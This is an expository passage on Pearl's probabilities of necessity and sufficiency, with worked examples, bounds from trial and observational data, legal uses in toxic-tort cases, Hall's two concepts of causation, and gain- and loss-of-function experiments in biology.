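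3. If C does not occur, then Y = Y₀ = 0, so the effect does not occur either. These are exactly the cases with x′, y′ and Y₁ = 1, and their probability is P(x′, y′) × PS.
4. No case belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up to PNS.

At the wedding, 0.40 × 0.625 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, as it should be.

Pearl explains the difference between PN and PS in terms of processes. PS is high when the cause can produce the effect through an active process, and PN is high when no other process would have produced the effect anyway. He supports this with two results about adding something to a model.

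Suppose a second wedding had 100 guests just like these, except that all of them had taken a perfect antidote beforehand, and consider the 200 guests together. The antidote is an inhibitor, something that can block the effect. Nobody at the second wedding fell ill, so the guests who ate the dish and fell ill are the same 40 as before, and PN is still 25/40. But the second wedding adds 60 guests who avoided the dish and stayed well, and the dish would not have harmed any of them. PS therefore drops from 30/40 to 30/100.

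Suppose instead that there was no antidote at the second wedding, but the drinking water was contaminated and everybody fell ill. The water is an alternative cause. No guest at that wedding stayed well, so PS is still 30/40. But 40 more guests ate the dish and fell ill, and they would all have fallen ill without it, so PN drops from 25/40 to 25/80.

| | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| First wedding alone | 0.625 | 0.75 |
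| With a second wedding where all took an antidote | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| With a second wedding where the water was contaminated | 0.31 | 0.75 |

In general, inhibitors don't affect PN, because PN covers only cases where the effect occurred, so nothing blocked it. Alternative causes don't affect PS, because PS covers only cases where the effect is absent, so no alternative cause was at work. Both results require the added factor to be independent of who is exposed and of how each person would respond. For example, PN would rise to 1 if the only people to take the antidote were the 15 at the first wedding who ate the dish and would have fallen ill even without eating it.

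### Betting on a coin

A gambler bets on the toss of a fair coin. She wins a dollar if she guesses correctly and loses a dollar if she doesn't. She bets heads and wins, without seeing the coin. Was betting heads necessary for winning, sufficient, or both? Let x be betting heads and y be winning. The only background variable is the outcome of the toss.

| | She bets heads | She bets tails |
|---|---|---|
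| Coin lands heads | wins | loses |
| Coin lands tails | loses | wins |

She bet heads and won, so the coin landed heads. If she had bet tails, she would have lost, so PN = 1.

For PS, we start from a case in which she bet tails and lost, which means the coin must again have landed heads. If we change her bet to heads, she wins, so PS = 1.

We calculate PNS without evidence about how the coin landed. A bet on heads would win and a bet on tails would lose exactly when the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2, so PNS = 1/2.

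To check the identity, suppose she bets heads 60% of the time, whatever the coin does. Then she bets heads and wins 30% of the time, and bets tails and loses 20% of the time, so PNS = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The sum is the same however often she bets heads.

Her chance of winning is one half whichever side she bets on, so on Suppes's definition the bet is not even a prima facie cause of her winning. Yet given how the coin landed, the bet determined whether she won. Good's proposal gives the right answer if the coin landed before she bet, because the state of the universe when she bet includes the result. If the coin was tossed afterwards, his proposal gives the wrong answer, although PN and PS are the same in both cases.

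Assigning the bets at random does not help either. Suppose a bookmaker ignores the bet and pays whenever the coin lands heads. The gambler again wins half the time with either bet, but her bet never matters, so PN, PS and PNS are all zero. However many bets and wins we record, we cannot distinguish this bookmaker from an honest one without knowing the rule by which he pays.

*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, a chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, describes a medical version of the problem. In a large randomised trial, half the treated patients die, and so do half the untreated patients. Joe took the treatment and died. The treatment may affect nobody, in which case he would have died anyway. Or it may kill half the patients and save the other half, in which case he would have lived without it. The trial would give the same results in both cases.

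The statistician Philip Dawid regarded such counterfactuals as metaphysical. He objected that if the coin is tossed after the bet, we cannot say how it would have landed had the gambler bet differently, since even speaking the bet aloud might alter the coin's path. Pearl replies by supposing that somebody tosses the coin in a distant room, so soon after the bet that light could not travel between the rooms in time. It then seems clear that a different bet would have lost.

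This reply deals with the influence of the gambler's voice, but not with a coin toss that is pure chance. Pearl's models treat chance as ignorance of the background variables, so they assume that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. Lewis did not assume this. He said that an event E governed by chance causally depends on C if the chance of E would have been much lower without C. If the toss is pure chance and follows the bet, the chance of winning is one half whichever way the gambler bets, so by Lewis's definition the win does not depend on the bet. Pearl acknowledges the problem for quantum events. He suggests either giving up counterfactuals there or keeping only background variables that persist over time or that somebody could in principle observe.

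He also defends using counterfactuals about a toss that will never recur. "If I had bet tails, I would have lost" is useless for predicting the next toss, but it shows that the bookmaker takes account of the bet. A gambler who planned to cheat by hiding a transmitter near the coin would need to know that.

### The firing squad

A court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, the captain signals, and two riflemen, A and B, shoot. If it does not, neither shoots. Either shot would kill the prisoner, who will not die in any other way. Let x be A's shooting and y the prisoner's death.

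| | The court orders the execution | The court does not |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | both shoot, prisoner dies | neither shoots, prisoner lives |
| If we make A shoot | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |
| If we stop A from shooting | prisoner dies | prisoner lives |

For PN, we know that A shot and the prisoner died, so the court gave the order. If we stop A from shooting, B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Therefore PN = 0.

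For PS, we know that A did not shoot and the prisoner is alive, so there was no order. If A had shot anyway, the prisoner would have died, so PS = 1.

PNS is the probability that the prisoner would die if A shot and live if A did not. This is true only if there is no order, so PNS = 1/2. (Pearl's text says it is true when there is an order, apparently by a slip, but the value is the same.) The identity gives the same result, PNS = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

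Conditional probabilities would be badly misleading here. The prisoner always dies when A shoots and never dies when A does not, so P(y|x) = 1 and P(y|x′) = 0. By the definitions that compare classes of cases, A's shot is both necessary and sufficient for the death. But A holds fire only when there is no order. If we prevented A from shooting, the prisoner would still die half the time, and he would always die when the court had ordered the execution.

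PN is also zero for B's shot by the same reasoning. Under the but-for test, then, neither man's shot caused the death, though the two men plainly brought it about together. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several repairs. Pearl suggests that PS may help, because each man's shot has a PS of 1.

### Why explanations need both

Someone fires at a person from 1,000 metres away and kills him. Suppose that only one such shot in 100 would hit, and that nothing else was going to kill the victim. PS is then 0.01, because if nobody had fired yet, such a shot would probably miss. PN is 1, because the victim would have lived if the shooter had not fired. The wind and the distance are inhibitors, but we know that they did not stop this bullet, because the victim died.

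Pearl observes that if we explained events only by what tends to produce them, we could not explain a death by a particular shot, although a court would give decisive weight to the fact that the shot hit. If we explained events only by what they could not have happened without, we would explain every fire by the oxygen in the room. He concludes that necessity and sufficiency are independent aspects of causation, its "two faces" (Pearl 2013, *Probability of Causation*), and that a good explanation has to respect both.

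The examples include all four extreme combinations.

| Supposed cause | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Betting heads, with an honest bookmaker | 1 | 1 |
| The shot from 1,000 metres | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rifleman A's shot | 0 | 1 |
| Betting heads, with a bookmaker who ignores the bet | 0 | 0 |

However, PN and PS are not entirely independent. PN is above zero only if some of the people who were exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. PS is above zero only if some of those who were not exposed and stayed well would have fallen ill with it. Both require people of the same type, those who fall ill if and only if exposed. If exposure is unrelated to type, as in a randomised trial, people of this type will be in both groups or in neither, so PN and PS are either both positive or both zero. In the firing squad, PN can be 0 while PS is 1 only because the captain's signal controls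 both riflemen. A's shot would make a difference only when there is no order, and in that case A does not shoot.

PS is also awkward to apply to a particular event. Suppose a single rifleman hits and kills 99% of the time, and the prisoner has a small chance of dying of fright. The rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies. PS is 0.99. Then a doctor finds the bullet in the prisoner's leg and concludes that he died of fright. This shot was not enough to kill him, but we cannot account for that by adding the doctor's finding to the evidence in the definition of PS, because that would give the probability that a living prisoner with a bullet already in his leg would die if the rifleman shot him.

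Pearl solves this by conditioning on what the doctor would have found if the rifleman had fired. We imagine that the rifleman has not fired, that the prisoner is alive, and that a shot would have hit the prisoner in the leg. In that situation a shot would not kill the prisoner, so the revised PS is zero. PN needs no such adjustment, because it is already about the world in which the doctor found the bullet. To calculate the revised PS, we need a model that includes where the bullet lands, not just whether shooting leads to death.

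### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall reached a similar division in a different way. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, he argues that "cause" stands for two relations between events. One is dependence, the but-for relation between distinct events. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another.

Production and dependence usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw produces the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In another case, heavy rain falls in April, and there are electrical storms in May and June. The rain leaves the forest too wet to burn in May, but lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, and there would have been no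 June fire. The June fire therefore depends on the rain, but the rain did not produce it.

Hall argues for two concepts of causation because the principles people accept about causes conflict. One principle, which he calls Dependence, is that C is a cause of E if E would not have occurred without C. Another, Intrinsicness, is that the causal structure of a process depends only on the laws and on what the process itself is like, not on what else is going on nearby. If there had been no storms in May, the rain, the forest and the June lightning could have been just the same, and nobody would call the rain a cause of the fire. Intrinsicness implies that adding the May storms cannot make the rain a cause, but Dependence implies that it does.

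Hall finds similar conflicts with two other principles, Transitivity (a cause of a cause is also a cause) and Locality (an unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect). He assigns these and Intrinsicness to production. He assigns to dependence the principle that omissions, such as a gardener's failure to water the plants, can be causes. He admits that his only positive argument for this grouping is that it is the simplest that avoids the conflicts he found.

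Pearl suggests that dependence corresponds to necessity and production to sufficiency, and that PS might therefore serve as the basis for a formal account of production. The first correspondence is right, since PN is the probability that the effect depended on the cause. The second is doubtful, because production is a relation between two events that have occurred, and PS measures how well a cause would work where it has not yet been tried. The shot from 1,000 metres produced the death although its PS is 0.01, and the bullet in the prisoner's leg did not produce his death although its PS, before the doctor's report, is 0.99.

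Hall's own analysis of production uses a different kind of sufficiency, closer to Mackie's clusters. On his definition, a set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the laws guarantee that the later event would follow even if nothing else were happening at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. If there is only one minimally sufficient set at each moment leading up to the effect, its members are the producers. Requiring that nothing else be happening keeps one effect of a common cause from counting as a producer of another. For example, the Manchester hooters, sounding alone, would not send London workers home.

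When Billy throws too, there are two minimally sufficient sets, and the definition does not determine which throw produced the breaking. Hall compares Suzy's throw with one she might have made alone. Her throw would clearly have produced the breaking in that case, and by Intrinsicness a matching process has the same causal structure when Billy also throws. But the two processes do not match perfectly, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Hall leaves open how close the match must be. His analysis also assumes that the laws are deterministic, so it does not apply to events that happen by pure chance.

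Some philosophers resist splitting causation into production and dependence. Hall discusses the objection that only production is really causation. He concedes that production seems more central, since people hesitate over cases of dependence without production, but he replies that dependence plays the role of a cause in explanations and decisions. It also seems to be the only way an omission can be a cause. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, holds that there is a single kind of causal reality and that the two concepts belong to two levels of talk about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories fully reduces causation to something else, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts of cause.

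## Estimating the probability that one event caused another

To calculate PN, the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, we had to assume we knew whether each wedding guest would have fallen ill with and without the dish. Nobody knows this, because no guest both ate the dish and avoided it. Investigators have only counts of who ate what and who fell ill, so they can usually give only a range for PN.

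### What a trial leaves open

Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 60% of exposed people and 40% of unexposed people fall ill. At least three very different populations would produce this result.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill only if exposed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Ill either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Ill only if unexposed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Well either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
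| **PN** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In each population, the top two rows are the people who fall ill when exposed. They make up 60% of the population, and PN is the first row's share of that 60%. As with Joe's trial, we could not find out which population we have by adding more patients, because each person is in only one arm.

To find the full range for PN, let a be the proportion of exposed people who fall ill, P(y|x), and b the proportion of unexposed people who do, P(y|x′). Assume exogeneity, meaning that who is exposed is independent of how each person would respond, as random assignment ensures. Then a is also the proportion of the whole population who would fall ill if everyone were exposed, and b the proportion who would if nobody were. Let d be the proportion who would fall ill whether or not they were exposed.

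1. Those who would fall ill if exposed are ill either way or ill only if exposed, so PNS, the proportion who are ill only if exposed, is a − d.
2. Since d cannot be larger than a or b, PNS is at least a − b, and at least 0.
3. If a + b is no more than 1, d can be 0, and PNS can be as large as a. If a + b is more than 1, the two groups must overlap by at least a + b − 1, so PNS is at most 1 − b.

Therefore

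max(0, a − b) ≤ PNS ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

Under exogeneity, the exposed group has the same mix of people as the population, so PN = PNS/a and PS = PNS/(1 − b). Dividing the bounds on PNS by a gives the bounds on PN. In the trial above, PN lies between 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and 0.6/0.6 = 1. Pearl proves that no experiment can narrow this range, because for every value in it, some causal model produces the same experimental results.

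### When the exposure never protects anyone

In population 1 the exposure protects nobody. This is the assumption of monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Everyone who would fall ill without the exposure would then also fall ill with it, so d = b and PNS = a − b. Dividing by a gives an exact value:

PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the relative risk, P(y|x)/P(y|x′). Likewise, PS = (a − b)/(1 − b).

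Epidemiology textbooks often call the ratio (a − b)/a the "attributable fraction". Pearl and Jin Tian, in a joint paper of 2000, call this a misnomer, because the ratio compares two frequencies and measures attribution only if exogeneity and monotonicity both hold. If the exposure does protect some people, we have to add them back. Since a counts those ill only if exposed and those ill either way, and b counts those ill only if unexposed and those ill either way,

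PN = (a − b + proportion protected) / a.

The textbook ratio is therefore the smallest value PN can have, if a is larger than b.

James Robins and Sander Greenland found that a weaker assumption, that the exposure never lowers anyone's chance of illness, leaves the bounds just as wide as before. This assumption allows for luck in each person's outcome.

### Fallout in Utah

Pearl applies the formula to children in southern Utah who died of leukaemia after fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada reached the area. He adapted the figures from a statistics textbook for lawyers, and converted its years of observation into numbers of children by assuming that each child was observed for ten years.

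| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Died of leukaemia | 30 | 16 |
| Survived | 69,130 | 59,010 |
| Total | 69,160 | 59,026 |

The death rate was 30/69,160, or 4.34 per 10,000, with high exposure, and 16/59,026, or 2.71 per 10,000, with low exposure. The relative risk is 1.60, so PN = 1 − 1/1.60 = 0.375 if exogeneity and monotonicity hold. In that case, about 18.75 of the 30 children who died with high exposure would also have died with low exposure, and the fallout caused the other 11.25 deaths, or 37.5%. PS is only 0.00016, because nearly all the children in the low-exposure group would have survived high exposure too.

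Without monotonicity, PN lies anywhere from 0.375 to 1. It would be 1 only if the fallout had killed all 30 children and also saved about 19 others who would have died of leukaemia without it. Robins and Greenland argued that radiation might conceivably benefit some people, since doctors treat cancer with it. It is hard to believe that fallout saved about 19 children from leukaemia, but the table is consistent with it, so the argument for a value near 0.375 depends on what we know about radiation.

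Confounding is a more practical worry. Pearl suggests that terrain and altitude might affect both the fallout a child received and the child's exposure to cosmic radiation. To correct for altitude, we would compare children within each band of altitude and weight the bands by their share of all the children. This gives P(Y₀ = 1), the death rate if no child had had high exposure. Then, still assuming monotonicity,

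PN = (a − b)/a + [b − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y).

A small correction to the death rate can change PN a lot. If P(Y₀ = 1) were 10% lower than the low-exposure rate, there would be about 3.5 fewer deaths among all 128,186 children. We know how many low-exposure children died, so the whole reduction must fall on the high-exposure group, where about 15.3 children would have died anyway instead of 18.75. PN then rises from 0.375 to 0.49.

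### The courts' doubled-risk rule

In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show that the injury, "more probably than not", would not have occurred but for what the defendant did. This amounts to showing that PN is above one half. Courts have often accepted a relative risk above 2 as enough. Under exogeneity, even without monotonicity, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, which is more than 0.5 when RR is more than 2.

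The rule is much less reliable for dismissing a claim. The relative risk in Utah was 1.6, so a family relying on these figures would lose under the rule. But if the fallout had saved just four children in the high-exposure group, it would have caused more than 15 of the 30 deaths, and PN would be above one half. A relative risk below 2 shows that PN is below one half only if the exposure protects nobody.

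A further difficulty comes from the distinction Greenland and Robins drew in 1988 between the "excess fraction", which concerns whether a disease occurs by a certain time, and the "etiological fraction", which also takes account of when it occurs. Suppose that by the age of 80, 100 of 1,000 unexposed workers develop a disease, and 150 of 1,000 exposed workers do. The relative risk is 1.5 and the excess fraction is 50/150, or one third. But the exposure may also have brought the disease on ten years early in the other 100 exposed workers who developed it. In that case it harmed all 150, and each would have a reasonable complaint. Pearl's PN, like the excess fraction, does not take account of timing, because the counts in its formula do not include when anyone fell ill.

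In a 1999 study of a swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder, David Freedman and Philip Stark objected that figures for a population may not apply to a particular plaintiff, whose characteristics differ from the average. Tian and Pearl reply that if we considered every detail about the plaintiff, PN would always be 0 or 1, and the standard "more probable than not" would have no use. They take the standard to mean that courts should use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. The reply is fair, but it makes the verdict depend on what researchers have measured. If a genetic test showed that the relative risk was 5 for carriers of some gene and 1.2 for everyone else, PN would be 0.8 for a carrier and 0.17 for anyone else, though both would have had the same PN before the test existed.

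### Combining a trial with people's own choices

Tian and Pearl also show that a trial and ordinary records can together answer a question that neither can answer alone. They imagine a lawsuit, with invented figures, over the death of Mr. A, who took a drug to relieve a symptom. The manufacturer cites a randomised trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers all patients, whereas Mr. A chose the drug himself and died. The plaintiff also produces records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

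| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Own choice, drug | Own choice, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

PN is 1 when the trial is combined with the records of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves. The trial alone gives a textbook ratio of only (16 − 14)/16 = 0.125, which suggests that the drug probably did not kill Mr. A. According to the trial, 1.4% of patients die without the drug, so if none of the 2,000 had taken it, 28 would have died. The records show 28 deaths among those who did not take it, so none of the 1,000 who took it would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug killed both.

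Terminally ill patients avoid the drug when they have a choice. In the trial they were in both arms, and their deaths hid much of the drug's effect. The manufacturer wants the court to ignore the records because the patients who chose the drug may differ from those who did not, but the calculation uses that difference.

The same argument gives a general bound. Let p₁ be the proportion who would die if everyone took the drug, and p₀ the proportion who would die if nobody did, both as measured in the trial.

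1. Those who would die without the drug are the non-takers who died, the takers who died and would have died anyway, and any takers whom the drug saved.
2. So the takers who died and would have died anyway are at most p₀ − P(x′, y) of the population.
3. The takers whom the drug killed are therefore at least P(x, y) − [p₀ − P(x′, y)], which equals P(y) − p₀.

Dividing by P(x, y), the proportion who took the drug and died, gives

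PN ≥ [P(y) − p₀] / P(x, y).

In the lawsuit this lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Since no probability can be more than 1, the probability must be exactly 1. The argument therefore does not need to assume monotonicity, which would make the bound exact by ruling out takers whom the drug saved.

Tian and Pearl derive all the bounds by dividing takers and non-takers into four response types each and finding the smallest and largest values of PN, PS and PNS that fit the data. Narrower bounds would require further assumptions.

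| | At least the largest of | At most the smallest of |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0; p₁ − p₀; P(y) − p₀; p₁ − P(y) | p₁; 1 − p₀; P(x, y) + P(x′, y′); p₁ − p₀ + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y) |
| PN | 0; [P(y) − p₀]/P(x, y) | 1; [1 − p₀ − P(x′, y′)]/P(x, y) |
| PS | 0; [p₁ − P(y)]/P(x′, y′) | 1; [p₁ − P(x, y)]/P(x′, y′) |

For the drug, PS lies between 0.002 and 0.031, so a patient who survived without the drug would have had at most a 3.1% chance of dying from it. In the firing squad example, P(y), p₀, P(x, y) and P(x′, y′) are all one half, so the upper bound on PN is 0, which matches the direct calculation.

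The combined data also provide a partial test of monotonicity. If the drug never saves anyone, the death rate when some people take it must lie between the rates when nobody does and when everybody does, so p₀ ≤ P(y) ≤ p₁. The lawsuit figures satisfy this condition, since 0.014 ≤ 0.015 ≤ 0.016. A violation would mean either that the drug saves some people or that the two sets of patients come from different populations.

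The certainty in this example is fragile. If the trial had 1,000 patients in each arm, one more death in the arm without the drug would raise p₀ to 0.015 and reduce the lower bound on PN from 1 to 0. One fewer death would make the two data sets inconsistent, because p₀ cannot be less than the proportion of all patients who declined the drug and died, which is 1.4%. The method also assumes that the drug has the same effect on people whether they choose it or a doctor assigns it.

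### Dawid's objection

The manufacturer also argues, as Dawid did about the gambler's bet, that asking whether a dead patient would have lived is mere metaphysics. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the exposure at once, so it may seem meaningless to give a probability to that person being ill with it and well without it. The three populations at the start of this section show why the objection has force, since they have different values of PN but no trial of the exposure, however large, could tell them apart.

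Part of Pearl's reply is formal. A causal model gives such a statement a definite probability, as it did for the gambler's bet, but this does not show that anyone could check it.

Pearl takes counterfactuals in general to be predictions that hold as long as the mechanism and the background conditions persist. For example, Ohm's law states that the voltage across a resistor is the current times the resistance. If we measure a current and a voltage, we can conclude that twice the current would have given twice the voltage at that moment. We can't pass two currents through one resistor at the same time, but the claim is easy to test by doubling the current a minute later, because the resistance stays the same. Similarly, a patient's genes change little between one dose and the next.

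This works for effects that come and go, such as headaches, but not for death. Even for death, researchers might later discover a background variable, such as a gene, that separates people the exposure harms from people it protects. Trials within each genetic group would then distinguish the three populations. Dawid's objection is right about trials that record only exposure and outcome, but it does not rule out learning PN from other evidence. If outcomes depend partly on pure chance, however, there may be no such variable, and Pearl accepts that PN then has no unique value.

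The objection largely doesn't apply to the verdict in the lawsuit. The verdict depends only on the death rate the takers would have had without the drug, which an experimenter could measure by withholding the drug from a random half of the patients who ask for it. Dawid himself later worked on bounds for PN with Monica Musio and Rossella Murtas.

### Sample sizes and covariates

The bounds assume that we know the probabilities exactly. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, worked out how many people a study needs to estimate the bounds with a given margin of error. With m people in a trial, split equally between two arms, and n people in ordinary records, the margin for the bounds on PNS is at most about

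1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

A sample of 1,921 people in each data set is enough for a margin of 0.05, whereas an earlier method required 6,147. In simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people in each data set.

A margin of 0.05 is too wide to be useful when the outcome is rare. To know the lower bound on PN in the lawsuit to within 0.1, we would need to know p₀ to within 0.0001. That would take about 5 million patients without the drug, even if all the other figures were exact.

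Other work narrows the bounds by using covariates, which are facts about people such as age or sex. In the trial described earlier, half the treated and half the untreated patients died, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that half the patients were women, and that 80% of treated women and 20% of untreated women died, compared with 20% of treated men and 80% of untreated men. For a treated woman who died, PN is then at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. For a treated man who died, it could still be anything from 0 to 1. Across all patients, the lower bound on PNS rises from 0 to 0.3.

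Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, combined several covariates even with separate data on each one and none on how they occur together. In 1,000 simulated populations with six covariates, the average width of the bounds on PNS fell from 0.3965 to 0.3165. Using only the best single covariate achieved most of this gain, with an average width of 0.3247. They also used mediators, variables through which the exposure acts. With one confounder and one mediator, the average width fell from 0.2833 to 0.2308.

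Narrower bounds can change a decision. In an example from Deja (2026), *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, a health authority has too little vaccine and wants to give it first to the group with the highest PNS, the proportion who would survive with the vaccine and die without it. Trial data put PNS at 20% to 57% for older patients and 10% to 55% for younger ones, so the authority cannot tell which group's is higher. Adding records of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated can narrow the ranges to 20% to 40% for older patients and 40% to 55% for younger ones, which puts the younger patients first.

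Dividing people by many covariates leaves too few people in each group. Fifteen yes-or-no features give 32,768 combinations, and in one simulation with 5 million people in each of two data sets, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja merges combinations whose members make similar choices and have similar outcomes. With 1,500 people, a few merged groups narrowed the bounds on the probability by 80% to 85% as much as the full set of covariates allows.

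Sampling error can also make the bounds look narrower than they are. The lower bound is the largest of several estimates, and the largest is often too high by chance. Deja avoids this by using one half of the data to choose an estimate and the other half to calculate it. The resulting intervals contained each true bound in at least 93% of simulations, compared with as few as 78.5% for the usual method.

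### Outcomes with more than two values

All the formulas so far treat the outcome as something that either happens or does not. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2027) extends the use of covariates and mediators to exposures and outcomes with several values. In its invented example, a company claims that its drug prevents diabetes. The question is what proportion of people would stay free of diabetes if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each of these three results, taken alone, would occur in more than half the population, but without further information the proportion of people who fit the whole pattern could be anything up to 55.1%. Dividing people by family history changes this range.

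| Diabetes in the family | Free of diabetes with regular use | Prediabetes with occasional use | Diabetes with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | 77% | 93% | 3.3% |
| Second-degree relative only | 3.3% | 83% | 93% |
| First-degree relative | 80% | 3.3% | 90% |

If family history is the only confounder, at most 3.3% of people can fit the whole pattern, because one of the three results is rare in every row. In a second invented example, the drug acts only through blood glucose, and measuring glucose lowers the upper bound from 50.7% to 15.1%. But if the drug also acts in other ways, measuring the mediator hardly ever narrows the bounds. It did so in only 0.04% of 100,000 simulated populations with three-valued variables.

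For continuous outcomes, even monotonicity may not give an exact value. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) used records of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania to study babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers did not smoke. They asked how likely it was that such a baby would have weighed less than 2,500 grams, the clinical threshold for low birth weight, if the mother had smoked.

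If the recorded facts about the mothers account for all confounding, the probability lies between 0.063 and 0.143. If we also assume monotonicity, meaning that not smoking never lowers a baby's weight, the range narrows to 0.063 to 0.088. Under this assumption, a 3,100-gram baby would have weighed no more than that if its mother had smoked, but we still can't tell whether it would have weighed 2,700 grams or 2,400. If the two thresholds were the same, the outcome would again have only two values, and monotonicity would give an exact probability.

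## Laboratory tests that remove a factor or add it

Epidemiologists can usually give only a range for PN, but biologists who study animals can do better. They can breed nearly identical flies or mice, change one gene or one group of cells in some of them, and compare those with the rest. Such experiments come close to the ideal conditions for Mill's method of difference.

In a loss-of-function experiment, biologists delete a gene, or kill or silence some cells. If a trait or behaviour then disappears, they call the factor "necessary" for it. In a gain-of-function experiment, they switch on a gene or stimulate cells at a time or place where these are normally inactive. If the trait or behaviour then appears, they call the factor "sufficient". Geneticists have used the words in this way for about 70 years, according to *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg,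 2019).

Removing a factor gives evidence about its probability of necessity (PN), and adding it gives evidence about its probability of sufficiency (PS), so a factor can pass one test and fail the other.

### Command neurons

In 1964 C. A. G. Wiersma and K. Ikeda described nerve cells in the crayfish that command the beating of its swimmerets, the small limbs under its abdomen. Other physiologists began to call a cell a "command neuron" if stimulating it set off some behaviour. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss were then studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that seemed an ideal candidate, but stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and only modified activity that was already under way. Some authors still called the matching cells in related species command neurons, and this persuaded Kupfermann and Weiss that the term needed a definition, as they recalled in *The Concept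 of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990).

Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, proposed that a command neuron is one that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. An investigator has to do three things:

1. Record how the neuron fires when the animal receives a stimulus and responds to it.
2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the response.
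3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete response occurs.

If a group of neurons meets the criteria together but its members do not meet them singly, the group is a "command system".

Very few single neurons are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Goldfish have a pair of very large neurons called Mauthner cells, and one impulse in one of them bends the body sharply away from danger. But goldfish can still make fast escapes after researchers destroy these cells, because other pathways take over, so the Mauthner cell is not necessary. The blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) reports a count of only three neurons that meet both criteria, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The definition seems too strict here, because a backup pathway doesn't change what the Mauthner cell does when it fires.

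### Eyes on wings and legs

The fruit fly gene *eyeless* takes its name from a mutation, first described in 1915, that shrinks or removes the fly's compound eyes. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) pointed out in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene* that such mutants show only that eyes need the gene to develop. To find out whether the gene could also start eye development, they switched it on in other parts of the body.

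Halder and colleagues did this by crossing two strains of fly. One carried an extra copy of *eyeless* next to a stretch of DNA that responds to GAL4, a yeast protein that turns genes on. The other made GAL4 only in certain tissues, so the offspring switched on *eyeless* in those tissues. The researchers tried about 20 GAL4 strains, and only three produced offspring that survived to adulthood.

In one of the three, GAL4 was present in parts of the imaginal discs, the pouches of larval tissue that grow into the adult's wings, legs and antennae. All the offspring raised at 25°C grew extra eye tissue, which appeared on wings, antennae and all six legs. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. The extra eyes had lenses and a full set of light-sensing cells, and early evidence suggested these cells responded to light. In a strain that made only a little GAL4,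 the wings produced red eye pigment but no facets.

The mouse version of the gene also made eyes grow on the flies' legs, but they were fly eyes. The gene therefore started the process, and the flies' own cells supplied everything else. Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in building an eye.

They concluded that *eyeless* is "necessary and sufficient to induce ectopic eyes at least in imaginal discs" ("ectopic" means in the wrong place). The restriction to imaginal discs is essential, because *eyeless* is also active in the nerve cord and parts of the brain of a normal embryo, where no eyes grow. The word "necessary" is less secure, because the mutants lacked normal eyes, which does not show that ectopic eyes need the gene. Baker, Weasner and colleagues note in *Eyeless/Pax6 initiates eye formation non-autonomously from the peripodial epithelium* that the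 gene also controls the growth of the whole disc from which the eye and antenna develop, so a mutant may lack eyes partly because the tissue that would form them is stunted.

*Eyeless* is one of five core genes that *Dynamic Rewiring of the Retinal Determination Network Switches Its Function* describes as necessary for normal eyes and sufficient for ectopic ones. Passing these laboratory tests therefore does not rule out rival causes, whereas strict necessity and sufficiency would. This is partly because adding one gene can turn on others, as *eyeless* does with *sine oculis*, another of the five.

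### Silencing and stimulating the same cells

Researchers can now apply both tests to small groups of nerve cells. *A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice* describes about 160 neurons near the junction of the brain and spinal cord that are active when pups cry and when adults call to each other. Killing these neurons in adult males eliminated their calls to females. Stimulating the neurons with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, produced artificial calls whose features reflected the pattern of the stimulus.

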